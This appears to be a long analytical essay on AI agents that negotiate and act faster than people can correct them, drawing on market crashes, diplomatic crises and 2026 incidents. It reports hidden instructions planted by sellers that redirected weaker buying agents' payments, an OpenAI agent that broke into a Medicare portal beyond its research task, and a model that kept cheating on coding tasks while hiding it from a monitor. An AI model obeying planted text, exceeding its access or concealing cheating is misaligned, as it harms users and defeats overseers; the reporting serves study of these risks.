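Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The software isn't a legal person, so the contract binds the people or companies that used it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) therefore goes too far when it says that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

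Mistakes are harder to deal with. In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's highest court considered trades that software had made in April 2017 at about 250 times the market price, after a fault on a cryptocurrency platform. The platform reversed the trades, and the firm that had profited sued. A program has no beliefs, so the court asked what the firm's programmer had known when he wrote it. He hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, so the court ruled in February 2020, almost three years after the trades, that they were binding. Testing the programmer's knowledge works better for a program that follows fixed rules than for a language model, whose developer can't foresee how it will answer each offer.

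### Experiments with bargaining agents

In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents trade employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee's agent got $100 to spend. The agents then bargained on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Employees rated the deals about 4 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. But the interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, which he would have caught in a final check.

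Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which nobody exchanged the goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

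The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, so the results may not apply to strangers. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users of weaker agents lost money to users of stronger ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) describes two other failures from that study. Agents exceeded their users' budgets, and they sometimes failed to agree on deals that would have helped both sides. A payment system can prevent only the first failure, by enforcing the budget even if the agent ignores it.

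Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or contractor that met all the customer's requirements, such as particular dishes and live music, and could question the businesses' agents before paying. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

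The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 also reduced the total benefit to customers, by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

Every model strongly favored the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Businesses in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by cutting prices. The marketplace could correct much of this bias by collecting offers for 30 seconds and presenting them together in random order. The wait would be short compared with delivery, which may take days.

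Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, and hidden text written as instructions to the customer's agent. Almost none of this worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the cheating business. Newer models may do better, but customers who use old or cheap ones would still be exposed.

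### What agents buy today

Companies have gone further than consumers in using agents to negotiate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts across thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP also use automated negotiation tools. In China, Alibaba offers agents that bargain with suppliers. Some of these negotiations still move at human speed, because a supplier may have a person answer the agent.

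Consumers have barely started using AI agents to shop. According to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is 0.05 percent of the $40 billion in payments Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. Stripe's head of economic research called agent shopping a "three-month-old technology" and said people who use it seem to be coming back.

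Sellers can also refuse to deal with agents. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) explains that an agent can now fill a grocery cart and pay, but only if the retailer allows it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents.

### What faster bargaining could save

The savings from using AI agents to negotiate are clearest on small contracts. Suppose a purchasing manager could save 2 percent on a $10,000 contract by negotiating for four hours. At $60 an hour, the manager's time would cost $240, more than the $200 saved, so the company wouldn't negotiate. If an agent could get the same discount for $5, the company would gain $195 on that contract, or almost $1 million on 5,000 like it.

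Much of that gain would come out of the suppliers' income, so it isn't a saving for the economy as a whole. The economy gains when agents save people's time or find terms that suit both sides better, such as a lower price in return for faster payment. Agents can also ask about options that a business doesn't list on its website, so the customer doesn't have to phone.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two people whose agents want the same holiday accommodation. One agent gives way in return for a payment that it can spend on something its user wants more. Few strangers would bother to arrange such a trade themselves. Tomašev and colleagues also expect competition to push agents toward "high-frequency negotiation", with ever more rounds of bargaining. Some rounds would find better deals, but others would only change who gets the larger share.

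### The flash crash

Speed also lets errors spread before anyone can respond. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a US mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, recounts that the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

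Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose software trades far faster than people can, bought contracts and soon sold them again. If this raised volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program would try to sell 2,700 in the next minute instead of 900, even if no new buyers wanted to hold them. High-frequency traders and similar intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them.

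Within 14 minutes, buy orders fell to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilized when trading resumed, and were almost back to their earlier level by 3:08 p.m. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later canceled them.

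Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded as prices fell. In an earlier draft, they concluded that these traders had made the crash worse but hadn't triggered it. Testing each program separately might not have revealed the danger, because it came from how the programs affected one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that such feedback loops may become more common as more fast-moving AI agents interact.

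### Knight Capital

A single firm's error can be just as fast. On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital switched to new trading software, but a technician had not installed it on one of the firm's eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after filling the customers' requests. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million.

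Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but staff didn't normally review such messages. The firm had no procedure for halting the software. Trying to fix the problem, employees removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the fault spread to those too. Fourteen months later, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

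An automatic limit could have stopped the orders before anyone understood the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, and at the average pace it would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second.

### How circuit breakers work

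A circuit breaker is an automatic halt in trading after a sharp price change. Under the US rules described in the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, all stock trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. These two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Each stock also has a price band around its average price over the past five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. According to TD Ameritrade (2020), market-wide halts happened only once before 2020, in October 1997, and then four times in March 2020.

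Circuit breakers suit exchanges for three reasons. First, an exchange receives all the orders on its market, so it can stop trading by ceasing to match buyers with sellers. In 2010 the five-second pause covered the whole E-mini market because those contracts traded on only one exchange. Second, everyone trades the same shares, so a fall in price is a simple sign of trouble. Third, most investors can wait 15 minutes without much harm.

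### Deals that nobody can halt

Currency trading has no single exchange, so it's a better comparison for agents that deal privately. On October 7, 2016, the pound fell nearly 10 percent against the dollar in about 40 seconds, then recovered most of the loss within ten minutes. In *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) studied a platform that usually handles 5 to 10 percent of this trading and estimated that the sell orders they observed should have lowered the price by only about 1 to 3 percent.

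An automatic pause may have contributed to the rest of the fall. When a futures exchange stopped trading sterling, some dealers elsewhere lost the prices they relied on. This encouraged more dealers to withdraw, according to the Bank for International Settlements, an organization for central banks, as quoted in The Independent. Noss and colleagues think it's hard to know how much the pause mattered. Still, halting one part of a market can make trading harder in the parts that stay open.

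How well a halt would work for AI agents depends on who controls them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents that belong to one organization, agents from several organizations that share rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A company can shut down its own agents, and a marketplace can pause all trading on it. On the open internet, nobody can see or stop all the deals.

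*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for agent economies. They would start with higher fees or rate limits for unusually fast agents and could escalate to a pause on all non-essential activity. This assumes the agents trade inside a controlled environment, but Tomašev and colleagues expect an agent economy to emerge by accident and to be closely connected to the human one. Keeping the two economies apart would require many organizations to cooperate.

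Payment networks could block some private deals, but not those in which the buyer pays later. If the AI agents of 1,000 manufacturers read the same forged report of a copper shortage, each might order an extra three months' supply from a different seller. No exchange would see the surge, and neither would a payment network if the invoices were due in 30 days. The orders could be binding before any manager heard of them.

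Each manufacturer could protect itself by capping what its agent may commit to in an hour, or by making large contracts binding only after a day. But a company that adds a delay when its competitors don't may lose deals to them, especially if other agents favor whoever answers first. Physical delivery also leaves some time to correct a mistake. A manufacturer may be able to cancel an order for copper that hasn't shipped, if the contract allows it, but it can't return computing time that its agent has already used.

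## How faster communication changed crisis decisions

An AI agent can commit a company to a contract before any manager hears of it. Ambassadors could once commit their governments in a similar way, because asking for instructions took weeks. In the nineteenth century, the telegraph cut the wait to less than a day, which left leaders less time to think.

Nickles (2003), in *Under the Wire*, studied how the telegraph changed diplomacy. Foreign ministries took over decisions from their envoys, and faster disputes encouraged more emotional choices. Public opinion also tended to push governments toward war when a crisis developed quickly. Steury (2004), a CIA historian who reviewed the book, notes that the public had generally formed its opinion only after a crisis was over. Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister, reportedly exclaimed that his first diplomatic telegram, received in the 1860s,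 was "the end of diplomacy" (Spokojny 2023, *Review Essay 516*).

Slow messages could do harm too. On June 16, 1812, the British government announced that it would suspend trade restrictions that had angered the United States. The US declared war two days later, weeks before the news could cross the Atlantic. With a telegraph cable, Congress would have known that Britain was giving way on one of the main American grievances, though it might still have declared war over others, such as the British navy's practice of forcing American sailors into service.

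### The Trent affair, 1861

In November 1861, during the American Civil War, Captain Charles Wilkes of the US Navy stopped the British mail ship Trent near Cuba and seized two Confederate envoys. He had no orders to do so, and Britain was neutral. An Atlantic cable laid in 1858 had soon failed, and a lasting one was still five years away. Letters between diplomats could take four weeks or more, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Trent Affair*. Rakestraw, in *The Trent Affair*, gives the sequence:

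| Date | Event | Days since the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| November 8 | Wilkes seizes the envoys | 0 |
| November 27 | London newspapers report it | 19 |
| November 30 | Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, softens Britain's demands | 22 |
| December 1 | The demands leave London by ship | 23 |
| December 17 | The US minister in London learns that Wilkes acted on his own | 39 |
| December 19 | Britain's minister in Washington informally tells Secretary of State William Seward of the demands | 41 |
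| December 23 | The minister delivers them formally, with seven days to reply | 45 |
| December 26 | The US agrees to release the envoys | 48 |

The delay helped to keep the peace. When the British cabinet drafted its demands, it didn't yet know that the North was celebrating Wilkes as a hero. News of the celebrations was still crossing the Atlantic when the demands were sent. Albert had added the hope that Wilkes had acted alone or misunderstood his orders, which gave President Lincoln a way to yield without humiliation. He might have found that harder to add if the news had already arrived by cable. By late December, Seward and most of the Northern public had realized that a war with Britain would probably make the Confederacy permanent.

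Britain's minister, Lord Lyons, could also decide when to deliver the demands. He tried to deliver them on December 21, but Seward asked for more time, so Lyons waited two more days before starting the seven-day countdown.

But slow news made the crisis more dangerous in London. For weeks the US minister there had no instructions and couldn't assure the British that Wilkes had acted alone. Meanwhile, Britain sent more than 11,000 soldiers to Canada. A cable could have carried that assurance much earlier, if Washington had been willing to give it while the public was still cheering.

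The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Trent Affair* lists slow news and Albert's edits among the reasons the crisis passed, but gives more weight to the likely losses from a war. The delay gave both governments time to weigh those losses. It probably wouldn't have prevented a war that either of them wanted.

### The July crisis, 1914

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia. Germany backed Austria-Hungary, Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. *Cousins on the Brink* (Žukas, 2026) traces the messages that followed. Mobilization meant calling up reservists and moving armies toward the frontier.

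| Date | Message or order | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia its demands | 48 hours |
| July 28 | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | |
| July 29 | The Tsar orders general mobilization, then cancels it | |
| July 30 | The Tsar orders it again | |
| July 31 | Germany demands that Russia cancel it | Until 11 a.m. the next day |
| July 31 | Germany asks whether France will stay neutral | 18 hours |
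| August 1 | Germany mobilizes and declares war on Russia | |
| August 4 | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany | |

The 18-hour limit comes from Martel's *The month that changed the world* (2014). Washington had seven days to answer in 1861, after weeks to anticipate the demands, while Serbia had only two days in 1914. Other governments learned the terms by midday on July 24, which left them about 30 hours to decide what to advise. The telegraph let them send advice in that time, and Martel reports that Russia, France and Britain all urged Serbia to be accommodating before the deadline.

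On the evening of July 29, the German Kaiser warned the Tsar by telegram that Russian military action would endanger Germany's attempt to mediate. Within 20 minutes of receiving it, the Tsar replaced general mobilization with mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone. The next day, his foreign minister persuaded him to restore general mobilization.

Early on July 30, another telegram from the Tsar made matters worse. He explained that Russia had decided on its military measures five days earlier, as a defense against Austria-Hungary. This angered the Kaiser, who believed he had been mediating in good faith.

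The volume of messages was also a problem, because clerks had to encipher each outgoing telegram and decipher each incoming one. The French ambassador to Russia wrote on July 27 that telegrams and calls were overwhelming him. Other messages went by letter. On July 13 an American consular official in Budapest, under orders to save money, mailed his warnings of war. Steury notes that they reached Washington on July 27, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war.

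### Whether the telegraph mattered in 1914

A crisis can last for weeks and still leave most of the people involved only days to respond, as happened in July 1914. Steury argues that speed "certainly was not the issue" that month, because Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks to issue its demands. But its officials spent those weeks preparing in secret. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, the demands were essentially ready by July 12. Officials advised waiting because the French president was about to visit Russia. Martel describes how, when the demands became public, the president and his premier were at sea with unreliable wireless, and an inexperienced justice minister was running French foreign policy.

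Military plans are a better reason to think the telegraph mattered little. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilize. Russia secretly began preparing on July 24 and 25, and each day of preparation made the German plan less likely to work. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the war's origins, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that German generals pressed for action largely because they were learning of these preparations. Slower diplomatic telegrams would not have removed that pressure, since it depended on how fast the armies could assemble.

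But Trachtenberg thinks the military measures also frightened governments into negotiating, so military timetables didn't simply overwhelm the diplomats. After learning that Russia had mobilized against Austria-Hungary, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, cabled Vienna at 3 a.m. on July 30 to demand that it accept a negotiated settlement. On July 31 the British foreign secretary was ready to support any reasonable German proposal, and to stand aside if France and Russia rejected it. By then Russia had ordered general mobilization. Britain could have telegraphed such an offer at any time that week, but its foreign secretary decided too late.

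Whether another week would have prevented the war depends on what Germany wanted. Dale Copeland, a political scientist in the same forum, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement because it expected Russia to grow stronger. If so, a pause would probably have changed little. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) argues instead that Bethmann Hollweg took a "calculated risk" by backing a local war in the hope of splitting Germany's opponents. In that case, more time might have helped him see that the gamble was failing.

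Even with the telegraph, officials could hold back part of a message. On July 28, 1914, the Kaiser read Serbia's reply to Austria-Hungary's ultimatum and concluded that the reason for war had gone. He proposed that Austria-Hungary stop after occupying territory near Belgrade, but his chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, didn't pass the full message on to Vienna.

### Thirteen days in 1962

On October 16, 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The crisis ended on October 28, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

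For the first six days of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leaders didn't know that Washington had found the missiles, so Kennedy and his advisers could argue in secret. On the first day Kennedy favored an air strike. By the time he spoke to the public on October 22, he had chosen a naval blockade, which left Khrushchev time to back down.

Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that if the president and his advisers had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a very different and much riskier course. If events had moved ten times faster, the pace that would fit a century of technological progress into a decade, the crisis would have lasted little more than a day. The memoir plays down how aggressive Kennedy was at first, but White House recordings confirm that the group moved away from an immediate attack.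 Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington didn't know about, so an air strike followed by an invasion could have started a nuclear war.

Slow messages made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. On October 26, 1962, a conciliatory letter from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to get from the US embassy in Moscow to Washington. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered it, Moscow radio broadcast a tougher letter that also demanded that the US remove its missiles from Turkey. Soviet forces then shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had to guess whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or was losing control. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba, he had Moscow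 radio announce it to save time.

The time that helped in 1962 was therefore time to deliberate. Kennedy had it because of secrecy and because not all the missiles were ready. Faster messages between the two capitals would not have taken it away.

### The hotline

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, which began operating on August 30. It used teleprinters, which send and print text, not the red telephone shown in films. A cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio link as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other translated. The agreement required each side to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but it set no deadline for a reply. Written messages also let leaders consult their advisers before answering.

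Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, in what Israel called a case of mistaken identity. When US carriers launched aircraft toward the ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why, so that Soviet commanders would not take the flights for an American intervention in the war.

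The hotline could carry threats just as quickly. On June 10, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel didn't stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson sent the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. US and Soviet leaders used the hotline again during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan and the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbors.

### Speed that informs and speed that commits

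Johnson's message about the aircraft and Germany's demand of July 31 both traveled fast. Johnson's message informed Kosygin without requiring him to do anything, while Germany's demand forced Russia to commit itself by giving it less than a day to cancel its mobilization.

AI could speed up fact-finding in a crisis, but it could also lead rivals to demand faster answers. Suppose a government has 24 hours to answer a rival's ultimatum after a border clash, and its staff need 18 of them to find out who fired first. That leaves its leaders six hours to decide. If AI cuts the investigation to two hours, the leaders have 22. But if the rival expects faster answers and sets a four-hour deadline next time, the leaders have only two hours, less than the six they had without AI.

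Governments could use AI to speed up warnings and explanations while keeping a minimum wait before any attack that they can safely postpone. Similarly, a market circuit breaker stops trades but lets news keep circulating. However, its pause applies to every trader on the exchange, while a government that waits alone may fear, as Germany did in 1914, that its rival will use the time to attack. A hotline also doesn't lengthen the roughly 30 minutes an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

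In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't set a minimum time for making that decision.

### Maven and the Minab strike

Militaries already use AI to help choose ordinary targets. The Maven system, which the US company Palantir supplies to the American military, combines information from many sources and helps staff identify targets and plan strikes. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

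That is one target every 86 seconds. But if 20 teams had divided the targets, each team could have spent almost 29 minutes per target, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. The total therefore doesn't show whether human approval had become a formality.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in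 the strike.

If the intelligence was out of date, a slower process could have made the same mistake unless someone used the extra time to check recent images of the building. If officers ignored a warning, whether speed contributed depends on when they received it and how many other targets they were handling. A warning that arrived hours before the strike would point to a failure of judgment or procedure, while one that arrived in the last few minutes among hundreds of others would suggest that the pace contributed.

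## Whether correction can keep pace with faster action

Nobody can undo a mistaken air strike, but officers who learn of one can recheck the other targets on their list. The number of people harmed by a repeated mistake depends on how often the organization repeats it and on the correction time, which is the total time it takes to detect the mistake, decide what to do and repair it.

### How much harm happens before a stop

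If an organization commits r harmful acts a day, the number it commits before a stop is:

H = r × (detection time + decision time + repair time)

If an agency makes 200 wrong decisions a day and takes 180 days to correct the problem, it makes 36,000 wrong decisions. If AI lets it act 50 times faster but correct the problem only twice as fast, it makes 10,000 wrong decisions a day for 90 days, or 900,000 in total.

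Speeding up one part of the correction isn't enough, because the other parts still limit the total time (Amdahl's law). The table is based on an assumed split of the original 180 days into 120 for detection, 45 for decision and 15 for repair.

| | Detection | Decision | Repair | Total days | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 a day | 120 | 45 | 15 | 180 | 36,000 |
| 10,000 a day, correction twice as fast | 60 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 90 | 900,000 |
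| 10,000 a day, instant detection | 0 | 45 | 15 | 60 | 600,000 |
| 10,000 a day, instant detection and repair | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 450,000 |
| 10,000 a day, correction 50 times faster | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 36,000 |

Faster action can itself speed up detection. If journalists notice the fault once it has harmed 24,000 people, they notice it after 120 days at the old pace and after 2.4 days at the new one. But if deciding on a repair and making it still take a total of 60 days, the agency makes 624,000 wrong decisions before it stops.

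The number of wrong decisions an agency makes each day depends on how many claims it decides and how often it errs, not on how long each claim takes. If an agency starts answering claims in minutes instead of weeks, but receives the same number and errs at the same rate, it makes no more wrong decisions a day than before. If AI errs less often than the clerks did, the daily number falls.

Some harm can't be undone, so stopping its cause later protects only future victims. Australia refunded wrongful debts after Robodebt, but an agency can't make a published secret private again. Other harm can be reversed only for a limited time. If a thief moves stolen money out of reach after two hours, a bank that cuts its response time from ten days to one day recovers no more than before, while a bank that cuts it to one hour may recover everything.

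### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

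| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
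| September 24 | The public learns of it | 97 |

The agent retrieved non-public data, read parts of the portal's program files and created a test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

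Services Australia accounted for only five of the 88 days that passed before it confirmed the flaw. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public. An AI tool that read the inbox continuously would have saved about a day and a half, while a legal duty to report such breaches within three days of finding them would have saved 26 days.

Earlier detection would have saved the most time. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of test and training runs, far more than people could read, so software must have done most of the searching. But the review covered runs that had already ended. A similar check could have raised an alarm in June if it had been running while the agent was working.

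Live monitoring of this kind has worked in experiments. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model cheating on programming tasks, and caught far more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. However, when they trained the model not to reason about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

### The PHP flaws

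Software can also do some of the repair. In August 2025 the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix security flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and patched 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

Repairing PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, took much longer. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, which stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In August 2026, researchers at Calif, a security company, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop an attack that could seize control of computers running PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the next ten weeks, in which a small group kept the attack secret and prepared a fix that changed about 200 files.

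Attackers began trying to exploit the PHP2Shell vulnerability before a fix was released. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports an attempt on one of Amazon's decoy servers on October 17. Details leaked on October 20, and the PHP Foundation released the patches the next day. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and later millions.

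Website owners moved far more slowly. Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Qualys that owners had patched 199,000 of roughly 156 million PHP installations, or 0.13 percent, within 12 hours. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many spent the first day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and whether it had installed. The official patches covered only version 8.2 and later. Cran's *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* (2026) found that about three in four services that disclose their version ran an older one. Their owners had to upgrade PHP before they could apply the patch, and upgrading can break a website's other code.

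Even so, the mass hacking that many people feared didn't happen. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports from the following weeks, including one about an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that took control of 25 servers, some in a network linked to the US government. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

The number of known victims may be low because the attack was unreliable, rather than because sites were patched in time. Tsai quotes one explanation that the attack worked on a quiet test server but often failed on a busy one, where each new visitor rearranges the memory that the attacker needs to hit. A reliable attack could have reached millions of unpatched sites on the first day. If AI had written the patch in an afternoon, much of the ten-week wait would have disappeared, but each site owner would still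 have had to install the patch.

### Encryption that takes years to replace

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

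Detection therefore came early and the official response was quick, but replacing the old algorithms is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's target is 2029 and that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. AI can help find every place where an organization uses the old algorithms and rewrite the code, but it can't update equipment that wasn't designed to be updated.

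For some messages, replacement will come too late. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports a warning from the National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. They can store these and read them once they have a method. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows who is exposed:

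x + y > z

Here x is how many years the information must stay secret, y is how many years the replacement will take, and z is how many years until someone can break the old encryption. With a 2030 deadline, y is about four, so a message that must stay secret for ten years is at risk if anyone can break the old encryption within 14 years. Under the 2035 deadline, the figure would have been 19 years. AI can shorten y, but it can also shorten z by finding new weaknesses.

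The new standards may also need replacing. Research by Anthropic, unrelated to the weaknesses announced on December 5, made the company somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind two of the standards, though it found no practical way to break either. Security officials therefore want organizations to build systems that let them swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding everything. Such systems cost money to build now but would make the next replacement faster.

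### Appeals and AI arbitrators

Correcting a wrong decision about a person usually begins with an appeal. AI can assemble the file, find the relevant rule and draft an answer, which helps offices flooded with AI-written submissions. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties want settled on documents alone. The system summarizes each side's case, asks the parties whether the summary is right, and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews and signs the decision, so each case takes less working time but still has to wait until a person is free to handle it.

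AI can apply rules more consistently than judges do. In a 2025 experiment, Eric Posner, a law professor, and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and which outcome the precedent supported. GPT-4o followed the precedent however sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges had done roughly the opposite. Consistency helps in routine appeals, but a claimant with unusual circumstances may need a judge who will depart from the usual answer.

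Individual appeals can't keep up with a system that makes 10,000 wrong decisions a day, however quickly each is decided, because most people never appeal. But automated errors often have a common cause. If an agency has kept the data behind each decision, it can correct the formula and recalculate 900,000 cases in a day, which no agency could do with 900,000 separate mistakes by clerks. AI could also group similar appeals, so that 20 successful appeals about the same formula lead officials to check every case that used it. Someone must still have the authority to reopen cases in which nobody complained.

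### Automatic halts and rollback

On June 12, 2025, much of Google's cloud service failed after a faulty policy change spread around the world within seconds. According to Google's incident report, engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had disabled the faulty code about 40 minutes after the failure began. But one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many servers restarted at once that they overloaded a database.

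Google could respond this fast because it owned the whole system and needed nobody's permission. A benefits agency could prepare a similar response by deciding in advance when to stop. For example, its software could stop sending debt notices if people checking a random sample found errors in more than 5 percent. That would reduce the 45 days of decision time in the example to almost nothing. A stock exchange's circuit breaker works in much the same way. But a price fall is visible immediately, while an agency learns of wrong debts only if someone checks them.

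Rolling back a wrong decision corrects the record more easily than it undoes the harm. An agency can delete a false debt from its database in seconds. But if it has already passed the debt to a collector, and the collector has taken money from the person's wages, several organizations have to act before the person gets the money back.

### When the corrector makes the same mistake

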